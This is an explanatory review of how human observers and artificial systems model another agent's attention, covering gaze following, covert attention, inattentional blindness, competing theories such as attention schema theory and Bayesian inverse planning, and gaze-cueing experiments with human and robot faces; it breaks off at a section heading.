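# Modelling what another agent is attending to, in people and machines

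## What it means to model another's attention

Modelling another agent's attention means keeping a working estimate of what that agent is taking in and where its attention is likely to go next. People do this all day, drawing on others' eyes, heads and posture and on what they know about the situation, and use it to guess what others are thinking and what they will do next. Psychologists treat the skill as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, goals and perceptions to others. Ziman (2025), in *Modeling the Attention of Others*, counts it among the most important parts. Engineers want machines that share rooms and roads with people to have a comparable ability.

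Suppose two friends, Ruth and Tom, are talking in a café, and halfway through a sentence Ruth's eyes move to the phone on the table. Researchers would call Ruth the actor, the person whose attention is in question, and Tom the observer, the person who judges it. Tom could ask four things about what he has just seen:

1. Which way do Ruth's eyes point?
2. What is she looking at?
3. Did she choose to look there, or did something draw her eyes?
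4. Where will she look next?

Human eyes make it fairly easy to tell which direction someone is looking. Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) note in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* that the strong contrast between the pupil and the white of the eye may be an adaptation that makes gaze direction easier to read. But the line from Ruth's eyes may pass over a cup, the phone and the edge of a menu. To settle on the phone as her gaze target (the object or place she is looking at), Tom has to use the layout of the table, and perhaps the fact that people often look at phones.

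Whether Ruth chose to look is a different question, because the same eye movement fits either answer. Liu and Enns (2024), in *An action-observation method for studying social perception*, use a similar case, in which someone in conversation reaches for a phone either by choice or because it blinked unexpectedly. The answer matters to Tom because Ruth may well glance at the phone and return to her sentence if the screen lit up, but if it stayed dark, she may be waiting for a message or bored.

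Where a person looks next depends partly on what she is doing, but knowing the activity is not always enough to predict this. *When knowing the activity is not enough to predict gaze* (2024) gives the example of a driver who is about to overtake and has to keep switching between the car in front and the mirror. A passenger who knows about the manoeuvre still cannot say which of the two the driver will be looking at in a given second.

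A system that calculates gaze accurately could identify the direction and target of Ruth's gaze every time, yet be unable to explain why she looked or predict what her eyes will do next. Much of the debate about modelling attention concerns whether an observer, human or artificial, represents anything about the process that moves the eyes, or only where they are pointing.

### Attention, gaze and control

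Attention is the selection of some information for deeper processing, which makes acting on it more likely. Someone who follows one voice at a loud party and ignores the others is attending to that voice. Vision requires selection because the eyes deliver more than the brain can process in detail. Gaze, a simpler notion, is where the eyes point.

People usually look at what they are attending to, because only the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision. To inspect things, they move their eyes about three times a second, according to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*. Attention is overt when the eyes show where it is, as when Ruth looks at the phone to read it.

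Covert attention is attention to something other than what the eyes are pointed at. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to study it systematically. He fixed his eyes on a pinhole of light in a darkened room and found that he could still attend to a region away from it. *Uncovering Distinct Drivers of Covert Attention in Complex Environments With Pupillometry* (2025) gives the more ordinary example of a driver who keeps looking at the road ahead but notices a motorcycle coming up from the side. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that covert attention is also useful socially, because other people can see where we are looking and it helps to be able to watch someone without appearing to.

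Attention can be under endogenous control, where people direct it by choice, or exogenous control, where an outside event draws it. *The effect of offset cues on saccade programming and covert attention* gives the examples of looking up and down a street before crossing and turning to a light that flashes in the rear-view mirror. Either kind of control can operate with or without an eye movement. The motorcycle draws the driver's attention exogenously and covertly. A guest who keeps her eyes on her host while deliberately monitoring the door is directing her attention endogenously and covertly.

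### Following a gaze and sharing attention

Gaze following means working out what another agent is looking at from its head, its eyes and the surrounding scene. In people, it often includes looking at the same thing, as when a pedestrian stops to stare at a rooftop and passers-by look up. Many other primates also follow gaze.

Joint attention further requires that two agents attend to the same thing, each aware that the other is doing so. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, distinguishes this from mere co-orientation, as when a loud noise makes a whole group turn the same way without anyone keeping track of anyone else. He describes an experiment that tries to isolate the difference. A chimpanzee or a child came into a room where an adult was watching a video, and watched it too. In one condition the adult looked at the newcomer just as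 the video began, in effect acknowledging that they were watching together. Children afterwards chose to be closer to an adult who had given them that look. The look made no difference to the chimpanzees, although in an earlier study apes had stayed closer to a partner after watching the same video than after watching different ones. Eye-tracking researchers often use "joint attention" more loosely, for any period in which two people look at the same object at the same time. This is easier to measure, but it would also count two strangers who look at the same departure board without noticing each other.

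Theory of mind is broader still, since it includes attributing mental states that can't be seen in someone's eyes, as when Tom concludes that Ruth is expecting a call and hopes it will be good news. Researchers disagree about how much gaze following depends on theory of mind. *Mental State Attributions Mediate the Gaze Cueing Effect* says the idea that people follow gaze as a result of first attributing mental states is influential but controversial. In *Gaze communicates both cue direction and agent mental states*, Mayrand, Capozzi and Ristic (2024) frame the issue as whether gaze might convey where an agent is looking or what the agent perceives. The two coincide in most everyday scenes, so experimenters have to work to separate them.

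### Where gaze and attention come apart

Hooge and colleagues observe that eye-tracking researchers often use "gaze", "overt attention" and "attention" interchangeably. They quote the reading researcher Keith Rayner, who held that in the tasks he was discussing, the eyes and covert attention are mostly at the same place, or attention has just moved ahead to where the eyes are about to land. An observer who equated gaze with attention would therefore be right much of the time, but would misjudge attention in the remaining cases.

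Daydreaming is the most familiar exception. Hooge and colleagues describe a study in which four people read an entire novel on a computer screen, pressed a button whenever they caught themselves "zoning out", and occasionally answered a prompt about whether they had just been doing so. In normal reading, the eyes rest longer on rare words than on common ones. Before a lapse, that difference disappeared, although the eyes still moved along the lines. Later work with a different measure found a weakened effect on long words, so the decoupling probably comes in degrees. Some studies estimate that mind-wandering takes up as much as half of waking hours.

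People concentrating on one task can also miss an unexpected object in full view, even when they look straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count the passes in a ball game, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the scene (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*). For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and inserted into the last case a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty did not report it, although eye tracking showed that twelve of those had looked directly at it (*Error and discrepancy in radiology*). The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, which may have made it easier to miss. An observer relying on gaze alone, even with perfect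 tracking, would have wrongly concluded that those twelve had noticed the gorilla.

*Perspective-Taking* (2020) makes the same point using the example of a camera. A photograph taken from the position of a person's eyes, facing the same way, will accurately show the scene but not what the person experiences, because the person will not have attended to much of what is in the frame.

People can attend to something without looking at it. Guterstam and colleagues note that a caller can often tell whether the unseen person at the other end is listening or has been distracted by something in the room. They add that blind people must be able to model others' attention without seeing their eyes. In both cases, the cues have to come from speech, timing and context. A phone call can also draw attention away from what is in front of a person. Ira Hyman, a psychologist at Western Washington University,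 had a clown ride a unicycle past people walking outdoors. Only 25 per cent of those talking on a phone saw the clown, against more than half of those walking alone, according to the university's own account, Western Today's *Would talking on your cell phone cause you to have missed this clown?* An observer guessing which walkers had noticed the clown would have found phone use a useful clue, one that gaze direction does not provide.

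*Are you with me?* (Benedek, Daxberger and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people are not very good at detecting when someone's attention has turned inward. The researchers filmed the faces of ten people during four tasks. Two tasks kept attention on a screen: counting a tractor's journeys in a video, and solving an anagram that stayed in view. The other two turned it inward: imagining a walk on a beach, and solving an anagram that vanished after one second. Another 108 people then judged from the faces alone which way attention was directed. They were right 62 per cent of the time with five-second videos and 56 per cent with still images, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When the eyes were masked in the stills, they did no better than chance. Before starting, these judges had rated their own ability quite highly, but their ratings were unrelated to their performance.

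People working hard at a task looked outwardly focused whether they were or not, so the judges could not reliably recognise demanding inward thought. Effort may tense the face in a way that resembles concentrated looking. This suggests that the judges relied on visible signs that usually accompany outward attention, and were misled when those signs appeared without it. The 62 per cent result shows that a face carries some information about whether attention is inward or outward, but not that the judges understood attention beyond having a feel for how a preoccupied face tends to look.

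A system can follow gaze correctly without modelling attention, since gaze direction is only one of several sources of evidence that such a model uses. Guterstam and colleagues hold that the brain builds a simplified predictive model of attention, called an attention schema. In their view, such a model should distinguish between types of attention, such as a man "noticing" a red tie in his closet and "looking for" it. It should also represent how quickly attention moves between items, how clutter and conspicuous objects affect it, and how it shapes what people think, remember and do.

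### Why the ability is useful

Attention tends to come before action, so an observer who knows what someone is attending to has fewer possible actions to consider. *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* (Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of tea- and sandwich-making, which found that people typically fixate an object half a second to a second before touching it. Some looks come earlier, apparently to locate things for later steps. Someone watching the cook's eyes therefore gets a short warning of where the hand will go.

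A cook's gaze gives less dependable warning of the next action when the cook is distracted. Martinez-Cedillo and colleagues had people make tea and a sandwich while counting backwards, either by ones or, in the harder condition, by threes. When people poured the water and added the milk for the tea, their eyes led their hands by an average of 0.18 seconds if they were counting by ones and 0.08 seconds if they were counting by threes. That comparison rests on only ten people in each condition. Across both tasks, people counting by threes also looked more often at irrelevant objects. An observer who treated every glance as a sign of intent would therefore have less time to react and would be misled more often, but could discount some of the glances after recognising that the cook was distracted.

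Observers seem to use gaze to predict what others will do. In *Different but complementary roles of action and gaze in action observation priming* (2015), seeing an actor's eyes affected how quickly people turned to the target of the action. *Gaze Following Is Modulated by Expectations Regarding Others' Action Goals* (2015) reports that people followed another person's gaze more or less strongly, and sometimes not at all, depending on whether that person was looking at something that fitted the expected next step. It concludes that a key function of gaze following is to monitor and predict what others do. Sensitivity to control may also help. Observers anticipate a reach faster and more accurately when the actor chose its target than when a light dictated it, which Liu and Enns call the choice advantage.

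Knowing what someone has not attended to is just as informative as knowing what they have. A pedestrian who has not noticed an approaching car will not stop for it, even if his face is turned towards the road. An observer who relied on his gaze alone would wrongly expect him to stop, and that mistake could be dangerous.

Several kinds of evidence bear on who or what can model another's attention. Experiments on human observers can show which differences in an actor's attention people notice and, with good controls, which cues they rely on. Brain measurements can show whether observers' neural activity varies with the attention of the person they are thinking about. In simulations, researchers can add a model of attention to an artificial agent and see what changes, although Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) acknowledge in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural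 Networks* that attention mechanisms in such agents differ from those in brains. Tests on labelled images measure how accurately a system finds a gaze target, but not whether it understands why the person looked there.

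## Theories of how observers represent attention

Psychologists disagree about what happens in Tom's head when he sees Ruth glance at her phone. He may have a specialised detector that reads the direction of her eyes and registers that she sees the phone. His own attention may shift the same way as hers, without any thought about what she sees. He may treat her behaviour as evidence and infer what she is most likely looking at, given what she seems to want. Or his brain may run a simplified model of how attention moves and what it leads to. More than one of these explanations could be true, since Tom could have a reflex and also reason. But they lead to different predictions about cases where Ruth's eyes are a poor guide to what she is attending to.

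### A detector for eye direction

In 1994 the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen proposed that people have a "mindreading system" of four mechanisms. *Empathizing* (Chakrabarti and Baron-Cohen, 2006) describes when each one develops. In the first nine months, an infant has an intentionality detector, which represents anything that moves by itself as having a goal, and an eye direction detector, which represents eyes as looking at the infant or at something else. Between nine and fourteen months, a shared attention mechanism starts to combine their outputs. Between the ages of two and four, a theory-of-mind mechanism adds beliefs, pretence and other mental states.

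The two early detectors produce simple representations, such as "Mother sees the cup". The shared attention mechanism embeds one of these in another to give "Mother sees that I see the cup", which is roughly what joint attention requires. *Do the Eyes Have it?* (Langton, Watt and Bruce, 2000) divides the eye direction detector's work into three steps. The detector finds eyes or eye-like shapes, computes their direction from the position of the iris against the white, and attributes "seeing" to their owner. Only the last step concerns the other person's mind, and it depends on eye direction alone. A detector that worked this way would wrongly attribute seeing the gorilla to the twelve radiologists who looked straight at it.

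Baron-Cohen treats the detector as a module in roughly the philosopher Jerry Fodor's sense, meaning a part of the mind that handles one kind of input, works fast and cannot be switched off at will. If people have such a module, they should process gaze quickly even when trying to ignore it, and brain damage should sometimes destroy this ability but spare other kinds of face perception. Langton and colleagues review evidence for both predictions. For example, macaques that had lost part of the temporal lobe could not judge gaze direction but still did well on several other tests with faces.

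Chakrabarti and Baron-Cohen report that children with autism appear able to represent that someone sees or wants something, but are late to share attention and to understand false beliefs. They conclude from this that the later mechanisms are separate from the eye direction detector. They also note that children blind from birth can develop joint attention through sound or touch, so joint attention can't require the detector.

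None of this shows that infants are born with a detector for eyes. Baron-Cohen (1999), in *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?*, accepts that selective impairments in patients suggest a modular theory of mind but leave open whether it is innate or acquired. He describes the eye direction detector more modestly, as something that draws an infant's attention to eyes and so gives the infant a chance to learn what gaze reveals. The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson assumed even less. In their account, infants are innately drawn to face-like patterns, have a second mechanism for learning about faces, and watch eyes because eyes move a lot. Adults might then have a fast, specialised eye detector that developed through practice.

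The eye's structure may also make a special mechanism for detecting gaze direction less necessary. Langton and colleagues point out that as an eye turns, the visible white grows on one side of the iris and shrinks on the other. Ordinary cells in the visual cortex respond to that contrast, so the brain could estimate gaze direction fairly well with the same cells it uses for other visual tasks.

Baron-Cohen's account is most open to criticism for its emphasis on the eyes, because his system makes no reference to other visual cues to the direction of attention. If observers rely mainly on an eye direction detector, head direction should matter little when the eyes are visible, but Langton and colleagues describe experiments in which it mattered a good deal. People asked to report gaze direction and ignore the head were slower when the two pointed in opposite directions, as were people asked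 to report head direction and ignore the eyes. In another experiment, people responded to spoken words such as "up" while irrelevant faces appeared on a screen. The direction of the head and the direction of the eyes affected their speed equally and independently.

The account also has trouble explaining findings from infants. They follow a combined turn of head and eyes at three to six months, but show no sign of following eyes alone until fourteen to eighteen months, well after the detector should be working. A defender could answer that infants register eye direction before they can use it to find things, since four-month-olds already distinguish direct from averted gaze. David Perrett and his colleagues proposed a broader "direction of attention detector", which uses the eyes if they are visible, the head if they are not, and the body if neither is visible. Langton and colleagues think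 that even this gives the head too little weight. Some kind of detector may well exist, but it probably uses much more than the eyes.

### Orienting without attributing sight

A fast, involuntary response to someone's gaze doesn't show that the observer has attributed anything to them. In *Submentalizing*, Heyes (2014) uses the title term for general-purpose mental processes that produce behaviour resembling mind-reading without any thought about mental states. One such process is automatic orienting, in which a directional cue, which need not be a face, shifts the observer's own attention.

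Heyes developed the argument largely around the dot perspective task. People see a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a human avatar facing one wall. They have to confirm how many dots they themselves can see. They are slower when some dots are behind the avatar, even though the avatar is irrelevant to the question. Researchers who favour "implicit mentalizing" conclude that people automatically compute what the avatar sees, and that the mismatch with their own view slows them down. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* notes that these researchers regard eye gaze as the key factor.

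Heyes explains the delay without reference to seeing. In her account, the avatar's face and front work like the point of an arrow, drawing the observer's attention to one side of the room. The observer then registers the number of dots on that side as well as the total, and takes time to work out which number is the answer. In Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues' *Avatars and Arrows*, an arrow replaced the avatar in some conditions and produced a similar delay. In an earlier experiment, a rectangle with a different colour on each side produced no delay, which fits Heyes's account because the rectangle was asymmetrical but didn't point anywhere.

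Heyes objects to the possible reply that people attribute sight to arrows. People can talk about objects as if they had minds, but she argues that if any shape can trigger implicit mentalizing, no experiment could count against the claim that it occurs. She would take the reply more seriously if it came with its own prediction, for instance that arrows have the effect only when they are mixed in with avatars.

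Other apparent evidence of automatic mind-reading may have similarly ordinary explanations. In one experiment, adults watched a film in which a person turned away while a puppet removed a toy. When the person turned back, the viewers looked first towards the place where that person had last seen the toy, as if they expected the person to act on a false belief and reach for it there. Heyes suggests that the turning head distracted the viewers, so that they missed or forgot what the puppet did. If so, they would have looked there because they themselves thought the toy was still there.

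Automatic orienting could still be useful in ordinary life. If Tom's attention follows Ruth's to the phone, both will know it has lit up, and he can pause politely without considering what she sees. Heyes calls such processes a substitute for mind-reading. She also calls them a substrate for it, since a child whose attention regularly goes where other people are facing is well placed to learn what looking is. Her argument concerns the fast, unprompted responses that others have taken for mind-reading, and she does not deny that adults can think about what others see when they choose to.

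Her account predicts that an observer's response will depend on which way the actor is facing, not on whether the actor can see. She proposed testing this with two visors of different colours, one opaque and one see-through. Participants would try on both, then do the dot task with the avatar wearing one or the other. The delay should disappear with the opaque visor if participants are tracking what the avatar sees, but remain if they are only orienting, because the avatar faces the same way in both cases. Experiments using this design have given conflicting results, and Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, add that a response to opacity might itself come from experience, since people rarely act on things behind barriers.

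### Working backwards from behaviour

Orienting would take Tom's attention in roughly the right direction, but he would still not know whether Ruth is looking at the cup or the phone. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum offered a general approach to such problems in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They assume that observers expect people to act more or less sensibly, given their goals and beliefs. An observer who can predict what someone with a certain goal would do can also infer the goal from what the person did. In later work with Julian Jara-Ettinger, they extended this approach to inferring what the person perceives. Suppose a student walks past one food truck, looks round the corner of a building at a second parking space, and turns back to the first truck. An observer can infer that the student hoped to find a different truck in the second space and has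 now seen that it isn't there.

Bayes' rule gives the backwards step its mathematical form. For gaze, it says:

P(target | cue) ∝ P(cue | target) × P(target)

P(target) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to the person looking at that object before taking the cue into account. P(cue | target) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this cue if the person were looking at that object. The observer multiplies the two for each object, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

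Suppose Ruth is now across a room, too far away for Tom to make out her eyes. Object A, a newspaper, is 10° to her right, and object B, her coat, is 20° to her right. Her head appears to Tom to be turned 14°. Assume that she turns her head fully towards whatever she is looking at, and that Tom's estimates of the angle have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6°. The likelihood of the cue then depends on *d*, the gap between the object's angle and the apparent angle of the head, and is proportional to exp(−*d*²/(2 × 6²)):

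- For A, the gap is 4°, so the likelihood is exp(−16/72) = 0.801.
- For B, the gap is 6°, so the likelihood is exp(−36/72) = 0.607.

If Tom has no reason to expect one object more than the other, each has a prior of 0.5:

P(A | cue) = (0.801 × 0.5) / (0.801 × 0.5 + 0.607 × 0.5) = 0.401 / 0.704 = 0.57

The newspaper is slightly more likely. But if Tom knows that Ruth is about to leave, he might give the coat a prior of 0.7 and the newspaper 0.3:

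P(B | cue) = (0.607 × 0.7) / (0.607 × 0.7 + 0.801 × 0.3) = 0.425 / 0.665 = 0.64

The coat is now the better guess, although her head appears to point closer to the newspaper. Her goal favours the coat by about 2.3 to 1, while her head angle favours the newspaper by only about 1.3 to 1.

If Tom had a clearer view, so that his error had a standard deviation of only 3°, the likelihoods would be 0.411 for the newspaper and 0.135 for the coat. With the same priors, the newspaper would have a probability of 0.57 despite her plan to leave, so the answer would change again. The Bayesian account therefore predicts that knowing someone's goal will sometimes override a vague cue but rarely a precise one. It would count against this account if observers ignored goals when making their best guesses, or followed them just as readily however clear the cue was.

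That test works only if researchers measure the priors separately. Otherwise they could explain almost any guess afterwards by supposing that the observer had expected that object. Bayesian models also don't specify how the brain reaches its answer. Tom might calculate something like these probabilities, or use rules of thumb that give similar results in familiar rooms.

These models can also explain a great deal about goals but little about attention. Graziano (2019), in *Attributing Awareness to Others*, observes that most artificial systems for social reasoning, including Baker and colleagues', have focused on motivations, intentions or beliefs. In the food-truck case, we can reasonably assume that the student notices a truck once the building no longer hides it, but that assumption would fail for someone daydreaming or on the phone. A Bayesian observer could allow for this, but would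 first need some idea of how attention behaves.

### A model of attention itself

Attention schema theory, which Michael Graziano and his colleagues at Princeton have developed since about 2010, begins with how people control their own attention. Graziano and Webb's *The attention schema theory* (2015) describes attention as a competition between signals in the brain, in which the winning signals have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. A signal can win because it is intense, like a loud noise, or because it serves a goal, like a dull page that the reader needs to finish. To keep attention on the page, the brain needs some information about where attention is, how it is likely to move, and what will follow if it does.

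Graziano and Webb propose that the brain has an attention schema, an internal model that helps it control attention. They base this on control engineering, where a controller usually works better if it has a model of the thing it controls. The brain seems to control the body this way, using a model called the body schema. When someone's arm is numb and out of sight, this model becomes less accurate, so the person finds it hard to hold the arm still and may use too little force or too much. If the attention schema fails, people should still be able to attend to things, but with less control.

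The model is simplified, since a person can keep reading without information about neurons suppressing one another. Graziano and Webb compare the attention schema to colour vision. An apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which the brain reduces to "red", and that is enough for finding ripe fruit. The attention schema would likewise keep the useful regularities, for example that attention is limited and that attending to something makes it possible to act on it, but leave out how the brain produces them.

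The social part of the theory is that people use the same kind of model on others. Graziano explains why with a thought experiment about a machine that has to predict, from moment to moment, what a man will do in a small room. The room contains a brightly lit doughnut on a table, a puddle in front of the table and a phone on a dim shelf. Graziano generously gives the machine a full theory of mind. It already knows the man's beliefs, goals and tastes, and has a probability for everything he might do, such as 30 per cent for eating the doughnut. He argues that it still can't say when the man will act, because it doesn't know what the man is attending to at each moment. He adds this with a single equation:

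P(action) = C × P(prior)

C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the man's attention is on the object. If C for the doughnut is 0.1, the machine estimates a 0.03 chance that he will eat it at that moment. If he turns to it and C rises to 0.9, the chance rises to 0.27. The equation works only if the "prior" means the chance that he acts when the doughnut has his full attention. Graziano's description sometimes suggests that it means his average chance of acting, but then the probability should rise above the prior when he attends to the doughnut, which is impossible in this equation.

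The machine has to estimate C from outside, using clues such as the man's gaze, how conspicuous the object is and how much clutter surrounds it. The estimates also constrain one another because attention is limited. If the man is absorbed in the doughnut, C for the puddle must be low, and the machine can predict that he will probably step in it. If the phone rings, C for the phone goes up even though his eyes haven't moved, and he becomes less likely to reach for the doughnut. His attention will then tend to stay on the phone for perhaps half a second before it can move away. An eye direction detector would not register the shift to the phone until he looked round.

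Graziano admits that such a machine might not predict the man very well, and that people aren't especially good at predicting each other either. Predictions slightly better than chance would still be useful, so researchers can't judge the theory by accuracy alone. They also need to check whether observers' guesses change as a model of attention would predict. For example, observers should expect a ringing phone to interrupt an action, and they should treat a deliberate glance differently from one provoked by a noise.

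Attention schema theory is better known as a theory of consciousness. Graziano and Webb hold that when people say they have a subjective experience of an apple, they are describing their simplified model of their own attention to it. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) describes consciousness as closer to a caricature of something real than to an illusion. Many people will find this hard to accept, but researchers don't need to settle what explains consciousness to test whether observers model other people's attention. They can do so by asking observers to predict or judge behaviour.

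### From one's own attention to other people's

An obvious objection to the social part of the theory is that controlling one's own attention and judging someone else's are very different tasks. Tom's brain has plenty of internal information about its own state and can pull his attention back when it wanders. He can judge Ruth's attention only from her appearance, her behaviour and the scene, and he can't control it directly. A model that evolved for the first task might be useless for the second. Tom could also have learned how other people's attention behaves by watching them all his life, without using a model of his own attention.

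Graziano accepts most of the differences. He expects self-modelling to have extra layers, because it regulates attention as well as predicting it and has better information, but he argues that these layers are added to a shared core. This is plausible, because Ruth's attention is limited, sticky and easily caught by noises in much the same way as Tom's, so one model of those regularities could serve for both even if the evidence fed into it differed.

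The theory does not depend on whether animals first modelled their own attention or that of others. Graziano guesses that they modelled their own first, perhaps as early as the first vertebrates half a billion years ago, but he regards the opposite order as quite plausible too. Wolfgang Prinz's "import theory" proposes that people first attributed consciousness to others and only then to themselves.

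The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any difference between the two abilities could be attributed to the extra layers. The claim of a shared core therefore needs its own prediction, which is that damaging or disrupting a person's model of their own attention should also make them worse at judging other people's. If researchers repeatedly found one ability impaired and the other intact, it would be hard to maintain that the same machinery supports both. Researchers can also use brain scans to look for overlap between the two abilities, and they can give an artificial neural network a model of its own attention and check whether it gets better at judging other agents. Overlap on a scan would be weaker evidence than a joint impairment, because one brain region can have several functions.

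Observers might model attention very well even if there were no shared core. The social claim would then still hold, and only its proposed origin would be wrong.

### What the accounts predict

Three kinds of experiment can help distinguish the accounts. Blindfold tests, including those with goggles or visors, vary whether the actor can see without changing the direction of the head. Tests of control compare actions or eye movements that the actor chose with ones prompted by an outside event, as in the work on the choice advantage. In tests with scrambled sequences, researchers shuffle the order of a recording of where someone looked and check whether observers can tell it from the original.

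Most of these accounts were not written to address the second and third kinds of test, so several of the predictions below are inferences from the proposed mechanism. An observer can also pass a test by using surface cues. For instance, a shuffled sequence may contain unusually large jumps, which an observer could spot without knowing anything about attention.

| Account | Blindfold tests | Cues to how attention is controlled | Scrambled gaze sequences |
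|---|---|---|---|
| Eye direction detector | No "seeing" when a blindfold hides the eyes. If opaque and clear goggles hide the eyes equally well, the detector alone gives the same result for both. | No difference if the eyes point the same way. | No difference, because the detector reads each look separately. |
| Automatic orienting | The response stays as long as the head or body still points somewhere. | No difference unless the two kinds of movement look different and the visible difference affects the observer's response. | No difference unless shuffling changes something visible, such as the size of the jumps. |
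| Bayesian inference | Head direction stops counting as evidence of what the actor sees, and observers rely on goals and other cues. | A difference if observers expect chosen and prompted movements to look different or lead to different actions. | Observers prefer the real order when it fits a plausible goal. |
| Attention schema theory | Observers attribute no visual attention to the object, but may still attribute attention to sounds or thoughts. | A difference, because the model distinguishes looking for something from having one's attention caught. | Observers recognise the real order from the way attention normally moves, even when the goal is unclear. |

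## Experiments on following another's gaze

Studies of gaze following usually begin by measuring whether another person's gaze shifts the observer's attention. In the gaze-cueing task, a face on a screen looks to one side, and then a target appears on that side or the other. People tend to respond slightly faster when the face has looked towards the target. Automatic orienting would have the same effect, so this result alone does not show that people think about what the face sees. Researchers have therefore kept the gaze the same while changing what observers believe about it, filmed people looking at things in natural scenes, and blocked the gazer's view.

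### The gaze-cueing task

Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, used a typical version of the task. Each trial had five steps:

1. A cross appeared in the centre of the screen, and participants kept their eyes on it throughout.
2. After one second, a face appeared, looking straight ahead.
3. Up to a second later, its eyes moved left or right, or stayed where they were.
4. After another half-second, an F or a T appeared to the left or right of the face.
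5. The participant pressed one key for F and another for T.

The gaze did not help participants predict where the letter would be. The face looked towards it in a third of trials, away from it in another third, and straight ahead in the rest. Because participants kept their eyes on the cross, any benefit had to come from covert attention. In the first experiment, they took an average of 449 milliseconds to respond when the face had looked towards the letter and 458 when it had looked away from it. This 9-millisecond difference is the gaze-cueing effect.

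A difference this small only shows up in averages over many trials, but it is dependable. McKay, Grainger and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attentional orienting by eye gaze*, combined 423 measurements and found the effect in every type of task and with every type of face they compared. The size of the effect did not differ reliably between drawings and photographs, but it did depend on whether the face had first looked straight at the observer. One experiment in *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing* found an effect of about 30 milliseconds after eye contact. Without eye contact, the effect was 6 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from chance.

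People do not shift their attention every time they see someone look somewhere. In *Where Is Your Attention?*, Blair, Capozzi and Ristic (2017) counted responses that were unusually fast or slow compared with trials on which the cue pointed nowhere, treating these as signs of a shift. They found such responses on fewer than half of trials. They also cite evidence that people in natural interactions follow gaze only about a third of the time.

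When attention does follow a gaze, the shift can be hard to prevent. People attend to the side a face looks at even when they know the target is more likely to be on the other side, but when an arrow is misleading in the same way, they can direct their attention away from where it points. *Attentional cueing* (2024) also concludes that gaze is harder to override than an arrow. But the response to gaze is slow for a reflex. *Head and body cues guide eye movements and facilitate target search* notes that attention drawn by a sudden event typically peaks within 100 milliseconds. In *Mental state attribution and the gaze cueing effect*, Cole, Smith and Atkinson (2015) varied the delay between face and target and found cueing at longer delays but not at 100 milliseconds.

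Arrows are the standard comparison for gaze because they indicate a direction without seeing anything. Chacon-Candia, Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Are there quantitative differences between eye-gaze and arrow cues?*, combined the results of many experiments and found that gaze and arrows had equivalent effects, though gaze might be expected to have a bigger effect if it were special. They doubt that the classic task can reveal processes specific to social attention, and recommend looking for differences in kind rather than in size.

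*Eye-Gaze direction triggers a more specific attentional orienting compared to arrows* describes one difference between the effects of gaze and arrows. The target could appear in any of six boxes. When the boxes formed groups, an arrow pointing at one box drew attention to the whole group, but a gaze drew it only to that box. When the boxes were evenly spread, gaze and arrows had the same effect. Observers may therefore assume that a gaze is directed at a particular object, though they could have learned this just by noticing that eyes usually come to rest on one thing.

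### The same gaze with a different meaning

A 2005 experiment by Jelena Ristic and Alan Kingstone suggests that orienting depends on what observers believe as well as what they see. They used an ambiguous drawing that could be either a face wearing a hat or a car with wheels. According to Wiese and colleagues, the drawing shifted people's attention only if they believed they were looking at a face.

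In their first experiment, Wiese and colleagues showed 24 people two unambiguous pictures, one of a woman and one of a humanoid robot, with correct descriptions. The gaze-cueing effect was 14 milliseconds for the woman and 5 for the robot. The robot's appearance could have caused the difference, so the researchers showed the same pictures to 48 more people and changed the descriptions. One group read that they would see a human, and a robot whose eyes a human controlled. The other group read that they would see a human-like mannequin and a robot.

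| What participants believed they were seeing | Effect with the woman's picture | Effect with the robot's picture |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a robot | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| A human and a robot whose eyes a human controlled | 14 ms | 15 ms |
| A mannequin and a robot | 4 ms | 4 ms |

The size of the effect depended only on the description, not on the picture. Wiese and colleagues conclude that a gaze automatically draws attention, but only weakly, which accounts for the 4 or 5 milliseconds, and that people respond more strongly if they think the gaze comes from something with a mind. A later experiment, *Can the robot "see" what I see?* (2023), also found that the effect of a robot's gaze depends on whether observers attribute mental states to the robot.

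This is good evidence against a purely automatic response, but it reveals little about how people model attention. Participants only had to believe that the gazer had a mind, without considering what it was attending to. They may have found eyes under human control more interesting, and so paid more attention to which way those eyes moved. Wiese and colleagues similarly distinguish deciding that an agent can have intentions from working out what those intentions are.

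Gaze deflection is a better test of whether observers consider the reason for a look. Suppose Ruth is watching a stranger in a café and looks away as soon as the stranger notices. Her eyes now point at the window, but she turned to avoid the stranger's gaze, not to see the window. *Gaze deflection reveals how gaze cueing is tuned to extract the mind* (Colombatto, Chen and Scholl, 2020) found that a gaze shifts observers' attention much less when they see it as deflected in this way. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for low-level visual properties.

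A look is a weaker cue when it seems to be an escape from eye contact. An eye direction detector that treated each look separately would not explain this, because a deflected gaze has a direction like any other. Having looked at someone first does not by itself explain it either, since eye contact with the observer can make the next look a stronger cue.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that gaze cueing depends on the mental state people perceive behind a look. A more cautious explanation is that people have learned that there is rarely anything to see where someone looks after being caught staring. They could then ignore that sequence of movements without thinking about embarrassment or intentions. Even so, they would be distinguishing looks that have a target from looks that don't, which they could not do from the final direction of the eyes alone.

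### Finding the target in a natural scene

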